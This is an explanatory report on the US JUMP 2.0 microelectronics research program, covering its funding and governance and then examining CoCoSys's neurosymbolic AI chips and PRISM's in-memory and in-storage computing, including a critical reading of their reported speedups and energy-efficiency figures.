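# The JUMP 2.0 university research centers of the Semiconductor Research Corporation

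## How JUMP 2.0 is funded, organized and run

The Joint University Microelectronics Program 2.0, or JUMP 2.0, is a US research program that began on January 1, 2023, and pays university engineers to work on the chips and computer systems of the 2030s. Chip and defense companies and DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, fund the program jointly. It supports seven centers, each a team from several universities led by one of them. Each center has its own theme: hardware for artificial intelligence, communication, sensing, distributed computing, memory and storage, joining many chips in one package, or new materials and devices.

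The Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), a non-profit consortium in Durham, North Carolina, runs JUMP 2.0. SRC defines, funds and manages university research for its member companies. In return, members get research results, basic intellectual property and experienced students to hire, according to SRC's launch release. UCLA's engineering school put SRC's membership at 19 semiconductor companies (UCLA Samueli, 2023), while DARPA's *JUMP 2.0* mentions "more than a dozen" companies that help manage this particular program.

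The terms are generous to the sponsors. *JUMP 2.0 Consortium Targets Innovations in Microelectronics*, by the trade journalist Joel Williams, describes them as Adam Knapp, the program manager at SRC, explained them by email. Sponsors see all research, data and code before publication. They can use the work in products without paying for a license, or ask for a patent on it. Knapp also said the results are independent of "background IP", meaning older patents that could block their use. Since every sponsor, including direct competitors, has the same rights, the arrangement suits research that is still years away from a product.

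### Why the sponsors wanted long-range research

JUMP 2.0 funds research with a horizon of 8 to 12 years. In the call for proposals, SRC's *Joint University Microelectronics Program 2.0 (JUMP 2.0) Research Announcement* (2021), the sponsors asked for high-risk work that could lead to commercial and military uses between 2030 and 2035. For decades the industry had improved its chips mainly by shrinking transistors, the trend known as Moore's law. The Defense Department expected its needs to exceed what that trend could provide. DARPA's *Joint University Microelectronics Program*, which describes the predecessor to JUMP 2.0, argues that autonomous systems, secure communications and advanced imaging will need new computer architectures and algorithms as well as the most advanced factories.

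DARPA (2021) took its list of problems for JUMP 2.0 from SRC's *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors*. The five problems are analog hardware, rising demand for memory and storage, data volumes that outgrow the capacity to transmit them, the security of connected AI systems, and the energy that computing consumes.

Several of these problems arise because moving data takes time and energy. In an ordinary computer the processor and the main memory are separate chips, and data travels between them over wires. To change a signal from 0 to 1, a circuit has to charge the wire, which takes energy roughly proportional to *CV*², where *V* is the voltage and *C* the capacitance, the amount of charge the wire holds per volt. The wire's resistance slows the charging. Capacitance and resistance both grow with length, so the delay in a plain wire grows with about the square of its length. The edge of a chip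 also has room for a limited number of connections, so data is delayed there while the arithmetic circuits sit idle.

Engineers call the result the "memory wall". DARPA's *U.S. Electronics Innovation Leaps Forward Via Joint University Microelectronics Program* (2018) describes it as a 70-year-old bottleneck and mentions two ways around it: building processing into the memory chips, and stacking processors and memory to shorten the wires between them. A link that uses one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per bit and carries 10 terabits per second draws 10 watts just to move the data.

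### From STARnet to JUMP 2.0

DARPA and SRC have jointly funded university centers since 1998, when they started the Focus Center Research Program. STARnet followed in 2013, the first JUMP in 2018 and JUMP 2.0 in 2023. At a DARPA conference, Todd Younkin, then SRC's chief executive, put the budgets at $202 million for STARnet, $208 million for the first JUMP and $245 million for JUMP 2.0 (Younkin 2023, *JUMP 2.0 Overview*).

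Nearly all of the last increase in funding paid for an additional center. STARnet and JUMP had six centers each, and JUMP 2.0 has seven. The average center received about $34 million under STARnet and about $35 million under both JUMP and JUMP 2.0. After inflation, a center has less to spend than one did ten years earlier.

The totals can also change after a program starts. In 2018 DARPA expected JUMP to cost about $200 million. SRC later released another $26 million for 24 more projects at 14 universities, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Semiconductor Research Corporation releases $26M in new research funds*. The final total was $208 million, so at least part of that $26 million must have come out of the original plan.

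### How the sponsors chose the centers

SRC published the call on December 22, 2021, and held a workshop for applicants the next month. Only US universities could apply. Teams had until March 7, 2022, to send a white paper of at most six pages on one of seven themes. The companies and DARPA reviewed the papers, invited the most promising teams to submit full proposals by June 22, and told them how to strengthen their plans. The program's Governing Council was to choose the winners by August 23, which left the universities four months to prepare for the January start.

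Some of the competition's rules favored newcomers over the usual winners. Individual researchers and groups of up to three could submit two-page ideas. SRC would not fund these ideas on their own, but it passed the good ones to the teams still competing. At least a quarter of each center's faculty had to be new to SRC funding, and at least a quarter had to be early in their careers. Of the judging criteria, scientific merit had the most weight and cost had the least.

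The call also required applicants to set their own targets. Teams applying to run one of the five "system" centers had to name a quantitative "grand challenge" that they would meet before the program ended. Teams applying to run one of the two "technology" centers, which work on chip integration and on devices, had to define the measures by which they would benchmark their progress. Because the researchers wrote the 2023 targets as part of a competition, they had a reason to aim high.

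### The seven centers and their money

DARPA (2023) announced the seven winners on January 4, 2023. The directors in the table come from Younkin's slides and the funding from Williams.

| Center | Theme | Lead university | Director | Reported funding, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoSys (Center for the Co-Design of Cognitive Systems) | Cognition | Georgia Tech | Arijit Raychowdhury | $65.7 million, shared with CogniSense |
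| CUbiC (Center for Ubiquitous Connectivity) | Communications and connectivity | Columbia | Keren Bergman | $35 million grant |
| CogniSense (Center on Cognitive Multispectral Sensors) | Intelligent sensing to action | Georgia Tech | Saibal Mukhopadhyay | Part of the $65.7 million above |
| ACE (Evolvable Computing for Next Generation Distributed Computer Systems) | Systems and architectures for distributed computing | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Josep Torrellas | $39.6 million budget |
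| PRISM (Center for Processing with Intelligent Storage and Memory) | Intelligent memory and storage | University of California San Diego | Tajana Rosing | $35 million grant, $50.5 million with university money |
| CHIMES (Center for Heterogeneous Integration of Micro Electronic Systems) | Advanced monolithic and heterogeneous integration | Penn State | Madhavan Swaminathan | $32.7 million grant |
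| SUPREME (Superior Energy-Efficient Materials and Devices) | High-performance, energy-efficient devices | Cornell | Huili Grace Xing | $34 million, including university money |

With PRISM at $35 million, the last column adds up to $242 million, close to SRC's $245 million. The match is partly coincidence, because the column mixes SRC awards with whole budgets that include university contributions. At PRISM, ten universities add $15.5 million to the $35 million grant. SUPREME's $34 million comes from SRC and 14 partner universities. Cornell is contributing $7 million, and if the total includes that sum, SRC's award is at most $27 million. ACE's $39.6 million budget probably includes university money too, since it exceeds the amount planned for any center in the call.

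The $245 million figure appears to be the most that the sponsors planned to spend. The call offered each center between $5 million and $7 million a year, "depending on research progress and availability of funds", and seven centers at $7 million a year for five years come to exactly $245 million. NNCI, a network of university nanotechnology laboratories, instead reported $230 million in grants, without a breakdown. That is about $6.6 million per center per year, which is within the range offered. The first awards may have been slightly below the maximum, but that is a guess.

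DARPA's announcements of JUMP 2.0 do not give how much of the funding comes from DARPA and how much from the companies. For the first JUMP, DARPA announced that it would pay about 40 percent and the companies about 60 percent. If the same split applies to JUMP 2.0, DARPA would pay about $98 million and the companies about $147 million.

Summaries of DARPA's budget do not include an amount for JUMP 2.0. HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences* places the program in a project called Beyond Scaling Sciences. The budget line that contains this project fell from $293 million in 2025 to a request of zero for 2026 because DARPA was moving its basic research to a new line, for which it requested $360.5 million. The entry for that line, HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities*, describes a consortium of universities and companies that works on analog hardware, memory, data storage and energy efficiency.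 This is almost certainly JUMP 2.0, though the entry does not name it. The full budget documents are more detailed and may include the amount.

As for scale, $245 million is $49 million a year for the whole program. In 2023 SRC counted 141 faculty members, so the average is about $350,000 a year for each, and the money has to cover students, postdocs and university overhead. Actual shares can be smaller. Two UCLA professors in PRISM split $525,000 a year, and three in CHIMES split $850,000. Arizona Board of Regents' *COCOSYS*, an award record, lists $2.1 million over five years for two investigators, or some $212,000 a year each. (The same record classes the award as industry money, although DARPA pays part of it. The universities' own books are therefore no help with the split.)

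### Reviews, liaisons and mentors

Each center holds an annual review, at which researchers present their work to the sponsors. Between reviews, the sponsoring companies keep in touch through liaisons, employees who follow particular projects, meet the researchers and comment on the direction of the work. The number of liaisons grew from 157 under STARnet to 542 under JUMP. JUMP 2.0 had 541 over its first three years, 307 of them active in February 2026. Akshat Ramachandran, a doctoral student at CoCoSys, told Georgia Tech that working with industry had been a chance to steer research in "a more meaningful and impactful direction". The companies also get to know people they might hire, and the call requires the centers to help them recruit.

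The sponsors planned one larger checkpoint after two and a half years, in mid-2025. It allowed them to redirect work within the centers and the program, but not to reopen the competition.

DARPA assigned each center a mentor from among its program managers, who devise and run its research programs. For example, John Davies, whose field is electronic warfare and advanced processing, took CoCoSys, and the software engineer Matt Wilding took PRISM. The mentors attend the yearly reviews and talk with the researchers and liaisons. They also look for ideas that could seed new DARPA programs, which are a large part of what the agency hopes to get from its funding. Younkin listed nine DARPA programs as partly inspired by STARnet and seven by JUMP. He did not trace how any of them grew out of the centers' work, so the lists are SRC's own account of its influence. He gave a more specific example of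 a JUMP center that built a chip and a high-frequency antenna into a sheet of glass that serves as a base for other chips, then passed the technology on to SHIP, a Defense Department program.

In a separate scheme for undergraduates, SRC and the National Science Foundation agreed to spend $9.9 million over five years on research placements for more than 600 students, in 24 groups tied to the seven themes. The first six groups started in 2023 at universities including Carnegie Mellon, Michigan and Texas at Dallas. Only US citizens and permanent residents can take part. Younkin said this is because the defense industry needs more citizens with advanced degrees in the field.

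### What the program has produced, in numbers

The newest program-wide counts are from February 19, 2026. SRC's *Joint University Microelectronics Program 2.0* lists 1,007 current research scholars (SRC's term for students and other junior researchers) and 160 faculty members at 48 universities. A total of 1,368 scholars have taken part since 2023. The centers have filed 53 patent applications and received 16 patents.

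SRC no longer gives a figure for papers. It counts 4,292 items of "research data", a category that probably includes posters, theses and reports, since the centers must submit all of these. That number is therefore not comparable with the 6,224 publications that Younkin reported for JUMP or the 6,808 for STARnet. The last count of JUMP 2.0 publications alone was 179, in 2023, when the program was less than a year old.

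Patent applications are a fairer comparison, and JUMP 2.0 is behind the two earlier programs. STARnet produced 180 applications and JUMP produced 122. JUMP 2.0 added 28 in 2025, and at that rate it would finish 2027 with a little over 100. The gap may not matter much to the companies, which can use the results without a license whether or not anyone patents them.

None of these counts measures whether the hardware works. Even a tape-out, the point at which a team declares a chip design final and sends it to the factory, doesn't show that. It is a milestone, but the factory then needs months to make the chip, and the team can't measure its speed or power use until it arrives. CoCoSys taped out its chip for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, shortly before its 2025 review and spent the following year testing it. After those tests, the center's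 co-director, Anand Raghunathan, told Georgia Tech that the chip was substantially more efficient than widely used hardware.

The second distinction is between measured and simulated results. Researchers get a measured result by running a working chip or system and recording what happens. A simulated result comes from a model of the design, so its accuracy depends on the model. Simulation costs little, and it is the only way to study a machine that is too large or too advanced to build. But a model can leave out the small differences between one manufactured transistor and the next, or the power used to move data on and off the chip, and such omissions usually make the design look better than it is. Measured figures can also mislead. Engineers often express efficiency in TOPS/W, trillions of operations per second for each watt, and a chip can score very well on that measure if the figure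 excludes the power used by the memory beside it.

### When the program ends

JUMP 2.0 should run to the end of 2027. The call offered awards of up to five years from January 1, 2023, Younkin's timeline ran to 2028, and the Arizona award for CoCoSys is due to end on December 31, 2027.

Georgia Tech called the CoCoSys meeting in Atlanta on March 25, 2026, the center's "final Annual Review" and wrote that the team would work on a second version of its chip in the "final months" of its timeline. A center funded through 2027 would normally hold another review in spring 2027. The sponsors could have shortened the award, because the call made funding depend on progress and available money. But neither SRC nor DARPA appears to have announced a cut, and SRC's page listed 52 project starts for 2026 by February 19, against 16 in all of 2025. Sponsors would be unlikely to start so many projects if they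 were about to close the whole program. Georgia Tech also says that its other center, CogniSense, has a five-year timeline. Most likely, the program continues through 2027, and CoCoSys either winds down early or will have no formal review in its last year.

There is no sign yet of a successor, but it is too early to conclude much from that. SRC published the call for JUMP 2.0 about a year before the centers opened. On the same schedule, the call for a program starting in January 2028 would come out in December 2026.

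## CoCoSys and hardware for neurosymbolic AI

CoCoSys develops algorithms and chips together for AI that works alongside people. Its broad 2023 goals, listed on one of Younkin's slides, include "secure, robust, and seamless human-AI collaboration", a combination of neural, symbolic and probabilistic methods, and hardware that leads from current AI chips to "future cognitive architectures". Purdue University's *Purdue Engineering to play key role* gives digital humans and collaborative robots as examples of what the center had in mind. Younkin's slide gives numerical targets for CUbiC and ACE but not for CoCoSys, although the call had asked every system center for a quantitative challenge. If CoCoSys's proposal contained one, the sponsors have not made it public.

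The center's leaders made what Georgia Tech calls a "big bet" on neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic programs. Neural networks learn patterns from examples, but they provide little information about how they reached an answer. Symbolic programs follow explicit rules that a person can read, but they handle raw images and sound poorly. The leaders expected the combination to do better than either alone. They wrote their proposal in the first half of 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, a month before the center opened, and much of the field turned to making neural networks larger.

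### How vectors stand for symbols

Much of the center's hardware work uses visual puzzles called Raven's Progressive Matrices as a test. Each puzzle is a grid of panels, typically three by three, with the last panel missing. The shapes in each row follow a hidden rule (for instance, each panel has one more shape than the panel before), and the solver picks the panel that completes the grid.

An IBM program called NVSA, short for neuro-vector-symbolic architecture, solves these puzzles in two stages. First, a neural network turns each panel into a vector, a long list of numbers. The symbolic stage then compares this vector with a "codebook" of stored vectors with known meanings to identify the type, size, color, number and position of the shapes. It finds the rule that fits the complete rows and applies it to the last one, and a person can check which rule it used.

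The symbols are also vectors, which lets the program record which properties belong together. A network shown a red circle and a blue square may detect red, blue, circle and square without recording which color belongs to which shape. In a vector-symbolic architecture, each symbol has its own random vector, often with about a thousand numbers. Two random vectors of that length are almost at right angles to each other, so the program can still tell them apart after adding several together. To record that the circle is red, the program "binds" the vectors for red and circle into a new vector of the same length. It then binds blue and square in the same way and adds the two results. To find out which shape was red, it uses the vector for red to reverse the binding and looks for the closest match in the codebook.

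The binding operation is circular convolution. For two vectors *A* and *B* with *N* numbers each, the result *C* is

C[n] = Σₖ A[k] · B[(n − k) mod N],

where *k* runs from 0 to *N* − 1 and "mod *N*" means that the count wraps around at the end of the vector. With A = (1, 2, 0) and B = (0, 1, 1):

- C[0] = 1·0 + 2·1 + 0·1 = 2
- C[1] = 1·1 + 2·0 + 0·1 = 1
- C[2] = 1·1 + 2·1 + 0·0 = 3

So C = (2, 1, 3). Every number in the result depends on all the numbers in both inputs. This example takes nine multiplications, and the same calculation on two vectors of 1,024 numbers takes more than a million.

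### Why GPUs run it badly

Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, are fast at multiplying large matrices because they can fetch a number from memory once and use it many times. In circular convolution, a GPU can reuse numbers much less. The straightforward method writes out every shifted copy of *B* as a matrix and multiplies it by *A*, so the GPU uses each matrix entry only once. For vectors of 1,024 numbers, this is about two arithmetic operations per number fetched.

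In *CogSys*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, a desktop GPU from 2018. Its arithmetic units were 90% busy during matrix multiplication but less than 6% busy during typical symbolic operations, which used 78% to 91% of the memory bandwidth. In NVSA as a whole, the symbolic steps took 87% of the running time but involved only 19% of the arithmetic. Even if the neural part took no time, the program would therefore run only 1.15 times as fast (1/0.87).

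These shares depend on the program and the test. *Efficient Processing of Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial by much the same team, reports a symbolic share of 92% for NVSA and a time of 380 seconds for one puzzle task on the same GPU. For MIMONet, a program that processes several inputs at once, the symbolic share is 34%, so speeding up the symbolic part alone could make it at most 1.5 times faster.

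Better software could also recover some of the lost time. The fast Fourier transform, the standard shortcut for long convolutions, would reduce the million multiplications to tens of thousands. *CogSys* assumes in its memory analysis that the GPU uses the slower matrix method.

### CogSys and REASON

CogSys is a chip design that runs both stages. Its first change is to the algorithm, which stores a codebook vector for each attribute value instead of one for every combination of values. For five attributes with ten values each, that means 50 vectors instead of 100,000. The algorithm then finds the combination by repeated estimates. To update its estimate of one attribute, it removes its current estimates of the others from the panel's vector and compares what is left with the stored values of that attribute. It repeats this until the estimates settle, adding a little random noise to keep the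 search from going in circles. Together with 8-bit numbers, this reduces the memory for NVSA from 38 to 8 megabytes and keeps its accuracy on the RAVEN puzzle set about the same, at 98.6%.

The hardware is a grid of 16,384 small arithmetic units that can switch between matrix multiplication and circular convolution. For a convolution, one vector stays in place while the other moves past it, pausing for one cycle at each unit. The pause produces the shifts, so the chip doesn't store or fetch the matrix of shifted copies. With 1,024 numbers per vector, it can do about 680 operations for each number fetched, compared with two for the GPU. A scheduler also fills idle units with symbolic work from one batch of puzzles while the neural network processes the next. This flexibility adds 4.8% to the area of the grid with 8-bit floating-point numbers and 12.1% with 8-bit integers.

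The best-known result is a best-case speedup of 75.9 times on circular convolution alone, compared with a "TPU-like" array (a grid of the kind in Google's AI chips) that has the same number of arithmetic units. On whole puzzles, the speedup over GPUs ranges from about 4 to more than 90 times, depending mostly on which GPU is used for comparison.

*REASON* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) addresses a different kind of program, in which a neural network, usually a language model, works with a logic solver or a probability model. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for example, a language model suggests extra points and lines to draw, and a symbolic engine works out what follows from them. CoCoSys paid for part of the work on *REASON*, according to the paper's acknowledgements.

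REASON converts each logic or probability problem into a graph of simple steps with two inputs each, and deletes steps that are redundant or barely affect the answer. This reduces memory use by 32% on average. The hardware is arranged as a tree. In a logic problem, the controller at the root picks a value for one variable and sends it down to the units that check the conditions. If a condition is "*x* or *y*" and the controller has made *x* false, *y* must be true, and the unit sends that result back up. As soon as two results contradict each other, the controller drops everything still waiting on that path. Doubling the number of units adds only one level to the tree, so messages stay fast as the design grows.

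| GPU used for comparison | CogSys speedup | REASON speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson TX2 (small devices) | 90.8 | – |
| Xavier NX (small devices) | 56.8 | – |
| Orin NX (small devices) | – | 50.7 |
| RTX 2080 Ti (desktop) | about 4 | – |
| RTX A6000 (workstation) | – | 12.0 |
| V100 (data center) | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| A100 (data center) | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The team laid out the circuits for both designs in a 28-nanometer process and estimated their speed with software that simulates every clock cycle, but did not manufacture either one. The GPU times for REASON come from real hardware.

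REASON is usually summarized as 12 to 50 times faster than GPUs, but those figures make more sense as speedups of the symbolic part of a program alone. Wan and colleagues describe them as speedups for complete tasks, yet REASON leaves the language model to the GPU beside it. In AlphaGeometry, the language model takes 36% of the time on an RTX A6000, so cutting the symbolic time to zero would make the whole program only 2.8 times faster.

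Neither design is much faster than the A100, a GPU from 2020, and the case for them rests on energy efficiency. Wan and colleagues report that CogSys is 241 times as energy-efficient as an A100 and 748 times as energy-efficient as a V100. Both figures equal the speedup multiplied by 250 watts and divided by the 1.48 watts that CogSys uses. The plug-in versions of both GPUs are rated for at most 250 watts, and a GPU that spends most of its time waiting for memory usually draws less. The 1.48 watts also seem to exclude the external memory. The design assumes a memory bandwidth of 700 gigabytes per second, which at full speed would use 5.6 watts even at one picojoule per bit. CogSys would very likely still use much less energy than a GPU, but probably not hundreds of times less.

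### The 40-nanometer chip

CoCoSys has one manufactured chip with published measurements. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A 40-nm Programmable Heterogeneous SoC With 5.625/0.85 MB RRAM/SRAM*, published in the IEEE Journal of Solid-State Circuits. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, made the chip in a 40-nanometer process, which is old and cheap by today's standards.

The chip has ten neural tiles and two symbolic tiles, each with arithmetic circuits right beside its memory. The neural tiles use RRAM, which stores data as electrical resistance and keeps it without power. RRAM holds 2.2 times as much data in the same area as SRAM, the usual fast memory on a processor, so it suits the many weights of a neural network. But RRAM takes more than twice as long to read, so the symbolic tiles use SRAM. The symbolic tiles also contain the switchable arithmetic unit from CogSys, so at least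 that part of the CogSys design has now been built in silicon.

Liu and colleagues ran eight neurosymbolic programs on the chip, including a theorem prover, a program that predicts what the user of an assistive robot wants to do, and NVSA. Peak efficiency was 10.8 TOPS/W. They measured the efficiency of the neural tiles while the tiles multiplied matrices on every cycle, so the peak is probably more representative of neural work than of symbolic work.

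The second prominent number, a 6.47-fold reduction in power, is relative to the same chip without its power management scheme, not to GPUs. Software on a separate computer analyzes each program in advance to determine which parts of the chip it needs at each moment, and the chip switches off the rest. When there is little neural work, for example, the symbolic tiles can do all the arithmetic while the RRAM only stores data.

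Other research chips in Liu and colleagues' comparison table score higher on TOPS/W, with one reaching 12.1 and another 76.5. Both are made with a newer 22-nanometer process, and the second computes with analog signals, which saves energy but makes it more sensitive to noise. Neither was built for as wide a range of symbolic operations as the CoCoSys chip. The CoCoSys chip uses the least energy of any chip in the table to read a bit from permanent memory, at 0.247 picojoules. There is no measured comparison with a GPU, and no published number yet supports co-director Anand Raghunathan's statement that the chip is much more efficient than widely used hardware.

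This is almost certainly the chip that CoCoSys taped out shortly before its 2025 review. Georgia Tech's *CogniSense holds third annual review* (2025) mentions that CoCoSys unveiled a neurosymbolic chip at its own third review. Wan and colleagues described a chip with the same two kinds of memory and the same 10.8 TOPS/W in a tutorial at the end of May 2025, before the journal received the manuscript on July 2. Wan, Liu and colleagues list only this tape-out on the tutorial's companion website.

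According to Georgia Tech, the researchers want the second generation to build on what they learned from testing the first chip. CoCoSys does not appear to have announced a manufacturing process, memory size or date for it. The center has time to make and test another chip if its funding runs through 2027 as planned.

### Do language models reason poorly?

The case for neurosymbolic AI rests partly on the idea that neural networks alone are bad at reasoning. Georgia Tech wrote in 2026 that large language models summarize well but "struggle with reasoning". The center's director, Arijit Raychowdhury, said that many of the interesting problems in industry and academia "aren't solved by ChatGPT-like models". *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, by Belle and Marcus, rejects the view that "scaling is all you need" and points to large models' persistent trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning.

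The general claim that language models struggle with reasoning is no longer true, and the evidence for it in the center's own publications is old. *CogSys* reports that NVSA gets 98.8% on Raven-type puzzles, against 89.0% for GPT-4 and 84.4% for people, and that AlphaGeometry solves olympiad problems on which GPT-4 fails completely. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a symbolic engine.

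Today's models often write and run programs while they work, which makes them neurosymbolic in a loose sense. This supports the case for neurosymbolic algorithms more than the case for specialized hardware, because those programs run on ordinary processors and few of them need circular convolution.

The directors' other arguments are stronger. Raghunathan's main concern is reliability, since mistakes have "very real consequences" once AI controls physical machines. Winning Olympiad medals doesn't show that an AI is reliable enough, because a robot has to be right nearly every time, on easy tasks as well as hard ones. It is less clear that a symbolic stage would make a robot that reliable. A neurosymbolic system still relies on a neural network for perception, and if the network mistakes a square for a circle, the system will correctly apply its rules to the wrong shape. NVSA gets only 68%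 on PGM, a harder set of puzzles.

Symbolic programs have an advantage in explaining their answers, because they can show which rule they used and an engineer can check it. A language model can also write out its reasoning, but that text may not match the computation that produced the answer.

Low power may be the best remaining argument for this hardware. The strongest language models run in data centers, and a small robot that depends on one can't use it without a connection. A chip that needs a watt or two could go inside the robot, but such chips can do only narrow tasks so far. The 40-nanometer chip has 5.6 megabytes of RRAM, while a modest language model with seven billion 8-bit weights needs about a thousand times as much. REASON would work with larger models, but it needs a GPU to run them. The 40-nanometer chip's tests, including the one with the assistive-robot program, took place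 on a circuit board in a laboratory. A robot that makes better decisions because of this hardware would be much stronger evidence for the bet than another speedup.

Raychowdhury told Georgia Tech that CoCoSys had trained more than 150 students by March 2026. Some of its former postdocs now run their own research. Mohamed Ibrahim, who worked on the 40-nanometer chip, leads a laboratory at the University of Texas at Dallas, and Yan Fang teaches at Kennesaw State University. Kennesaw State students won two of the four poster prizes at the 2026 review.

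## PRISM and computing inside memory and storage

PRISM, which the University of California San Diego leads, is the center that works most directly on the memory wall. At its launch, *UC San Diego Leads $50.5M Center for Computing* (Patringenaru and Ismael, 2023) reported that today's systems spend as much as 90% of their time moving data between memory and processors. The center's director, Tajana Rosing, told the radio station KPBS that the share was "more than 90%" in the analysis of large data sets (Fudge, *UC San Diego heads effort to make computer chips work*). The share varies by program, so 90% is best read as a figure for data-heavy work.

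PRISM's solution is to process data where it is stored. Rosing gave the example of searching a video archive for one clip. Today a computer has to fetch the large video files and look through them. With PRISM's approach, it would send a short query to the storage drives, which would return only the clip. Rosing also promised that programmers could write applications as before, without changing existing ones, because an underlying layer would decide where each part runs.

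The center has four research themes: memory and storage devices, architectures, systems and software, and applications. In its first year it recruited 115 students, along with 17 interns and 9 full-time hires, according to UC San Diego. It does not appear to have published a newer count.

### What a 100-fold improvement would take

PRISM promises on its website "at least 100x improvement in performance and efficiency" in two kinds of application, which it calls "Personalized and Secure Drug Development" and "Deep Insights".

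Getting rid of data movement would not be enough to reach that target. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, 90 for moving data and 10 for computing. A machine that moved data instantly would still take 10 minutes, so it would be only ten times as fast. To finish in one minute, it would also have to compute ten times as fast. Real machines take time to move data. If the data moved 100 times faster, moving it would take 0.9 minutes, leaving 0.1 minutes for the computing, which would also have to run 100 times faster.

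Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If a program spends a share *p* of its time moving data, and a new design makes the movement *m* times faster and the computing *c* times faster, the overall speedup is

S = 1 / (p/m + (1 − p)/c).

The starting share matters a lot. At 99%, removing the data movement would by itself make the program 100 times faster.

Computing inside memory can also speed up the calculations themselves, because thousands of small circuits can work on different parts of the data at once. But the circuits are simple, so the algorithm has to suit them. The steps that use the most energy may not be the ones that take the most time, so a design can use a hundredth of the energy without being much faster.

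### Three places to compute

The most radical option is to compute in the memory cells themselves. An RRAM array stores each number as the conductance of a cell, which is the inverse of its resistance. When a circuit applies a voltage to each row, the current through each cell equals the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from each column add up on a shared wire. This lets the array multiply a vector by a matrix without reading out the matrix.

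Computing this way reduces precision. The sums are analog, so converters must turn them back into digital values, and the converters are so bulky that many columns usually share one. The cells are also unreliable. *Cross-Domain Acceleration of Open Modification Search* (Pinge, Song and colleagues, 2026), a comparison that PRISM partly funded, reports that the conductance of RRAM cells storing several bits each drifts by 10% to 30% in the first hour after writing.

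Digital circuits beside the memory give exact results and can do more kinds of operation. In DRAM, a computer's main memory, engineers can put a small processor next to each bank of cells, where it doesn't have to wait for the narrow connection at the edge of the chip. But the processors take space away from the memory, and DRAM factories are not good at making fast, efficient logic. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) of Google prefer to put the logic on a separate chip close by, although this reduces bandwidth somewhat. They call only this arrangement "near-memory", while Pinge and colleagues also use the term for processors on the DRAM chip itself.

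Storage drives hold far more data at a lower cost, and a drive that can search its contents doesn't need to send them anywhere. But flash memory cells sit in series along vertical strings, so a flash array can't add up currents from many rows at once, as RRAM can, and has to go through data one page at a time. Flash also wears out with repeated writing and supports little high-precision arithmetic, two of the obstacles that *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) lists for language models. Flash is best for data that is written once and searched many times.

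### One search on eight kinds of hardware

Pinge and colleagues compared all three approaches on a task from protein research. A mass spectrometer breaks up fragments of proteins and records the masses of the pieces as a spectrum. To identify a fragment, software compares its spectrum with a library of reference spectra, almost three million in this study. Chemical modifications shift the masses, so the study's "open" search has to consider many more candidates than an ordinary one.

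The method uses hyperdimensional computing, a close relative of the vector methods at CoCoSys. It turns each spectrum into a string of 8,192 bits and counts the positions at which two strings differ. Each string spreads its information over thousands of bits, so errors in some of them rarely change the best match. Pinge and colleagues assumed bit error rates of 7.65% in RRAM and 4.5% in phase-change memory, which stores data by switching a material between a glassy and a crystalline state. Even with 10% of bits wrong, the search found 94.5% of a reference set of matches, compared with 96.8% without errors.

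The table shows the search step alone, relative to a desktop GPU running the same method.

| Hardware | Where it compares spectra | Speed | Energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (desktop GPU) | Separate processor | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia H100 (data center GPU) | Separate processor | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Reconfigurable chip | Beside a storage drive | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| DRAM | Beside the memory banks | 1.9 | 66 |
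| RRAM | In the cells | 2.5 | 6,737 |
| Phase-change memory | In the cells | 23.1 | 16,188 |
| 3D flash | Inside storage | 17.0 | 4,912 |
| Ferroelectric 3D flash | Inside storage | 17.0 | 40,743 |

Of these, Pinge and colleagues measured only the RTX 4090 directly. They scaled up measurements from less powerful hardware for the H100 and the reconfigurable chip, and used models for all five memory designs.

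The fastest design, which uses phase-change memory, is 23 times faster than the GPU, so none of the designs reaches 100 times. It would be about 780 times faster than the conventional software for this search on the same GPU, but the new algorithm accounts for a factor of 34, and anyone with a GPU can already run it.

The energy results are much better. All four designs that compute in memory cells or flash far exceed the 100-fold mark, at least on paper. The published speeds and efficiencies imply that the GPU draws 330 watts and the ferroelectric flash about 0.14 watts. That is very little for a device that holds a terabyte, since an ordinary solid-state drive draws several watts when busy. At five watts, the flash would still be about 1,100 times as efficient as the GPU, instead of 40,000 times. The problem with the RRAM and phase-change designs is instead their size. Each has three gigabytes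 in the model, more than 500 times the RRAM on CoCoSys's 40-nanometer chip.

Pinge and colleagues tested the flash designs on a library too large for a GPU's memory. It held a billion reference spectra, or about a terabyte, which the GPU has to load piece by piece. The flash designs were about six times as fast as an H100 running the same algorithm, roughly the same advantage as with the small library. The advantage probably didn't grow because the GPU can compare each piece with all 46,665 query spectra before it loads the next, so loading adds little time per query.

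### Devices and chips

PRISM's device researchers are working on some of the memories in this comparison. Eric Pop's group at Stanford makes phase-change memory from very thin alternating layers of two materials. According to Pinge and colleagues, layered cells like these need less than 1 volt to program, compared with 3 to 5 volts for RRAM. Their resistance also differs more between the on and off states, which makes stored values easier to tell apart.

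In a 2023 slide, Younkin promised a "novel compute engine in 3D V-NAND", a form of 3D flash, to speed up very large AI models. The version in Pinge and colleagues' comparison is a model that draws on data from fabricated cells, and it searches a library rather than running an AI model. Its ferroelectric variant stores data in the electric polarization of a thin layer and would operate below 5 volts, while ordinary 3D flash often needs more than 30. PRISM does not appear to have built a complete engine of either kind.

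The center has also made smaller chips, some of which appear in the 2024 gallery on PRISM's website. One is a 40-nanometer chip, developed with TSMC, that computes in RRAM and learns to recognize new kinds of images from a few examples. Another uses ferroelectric transistors in GlobalFoundries' 28-nanometer process and is listed as eight times as energy-efficient as computing in RRAM.

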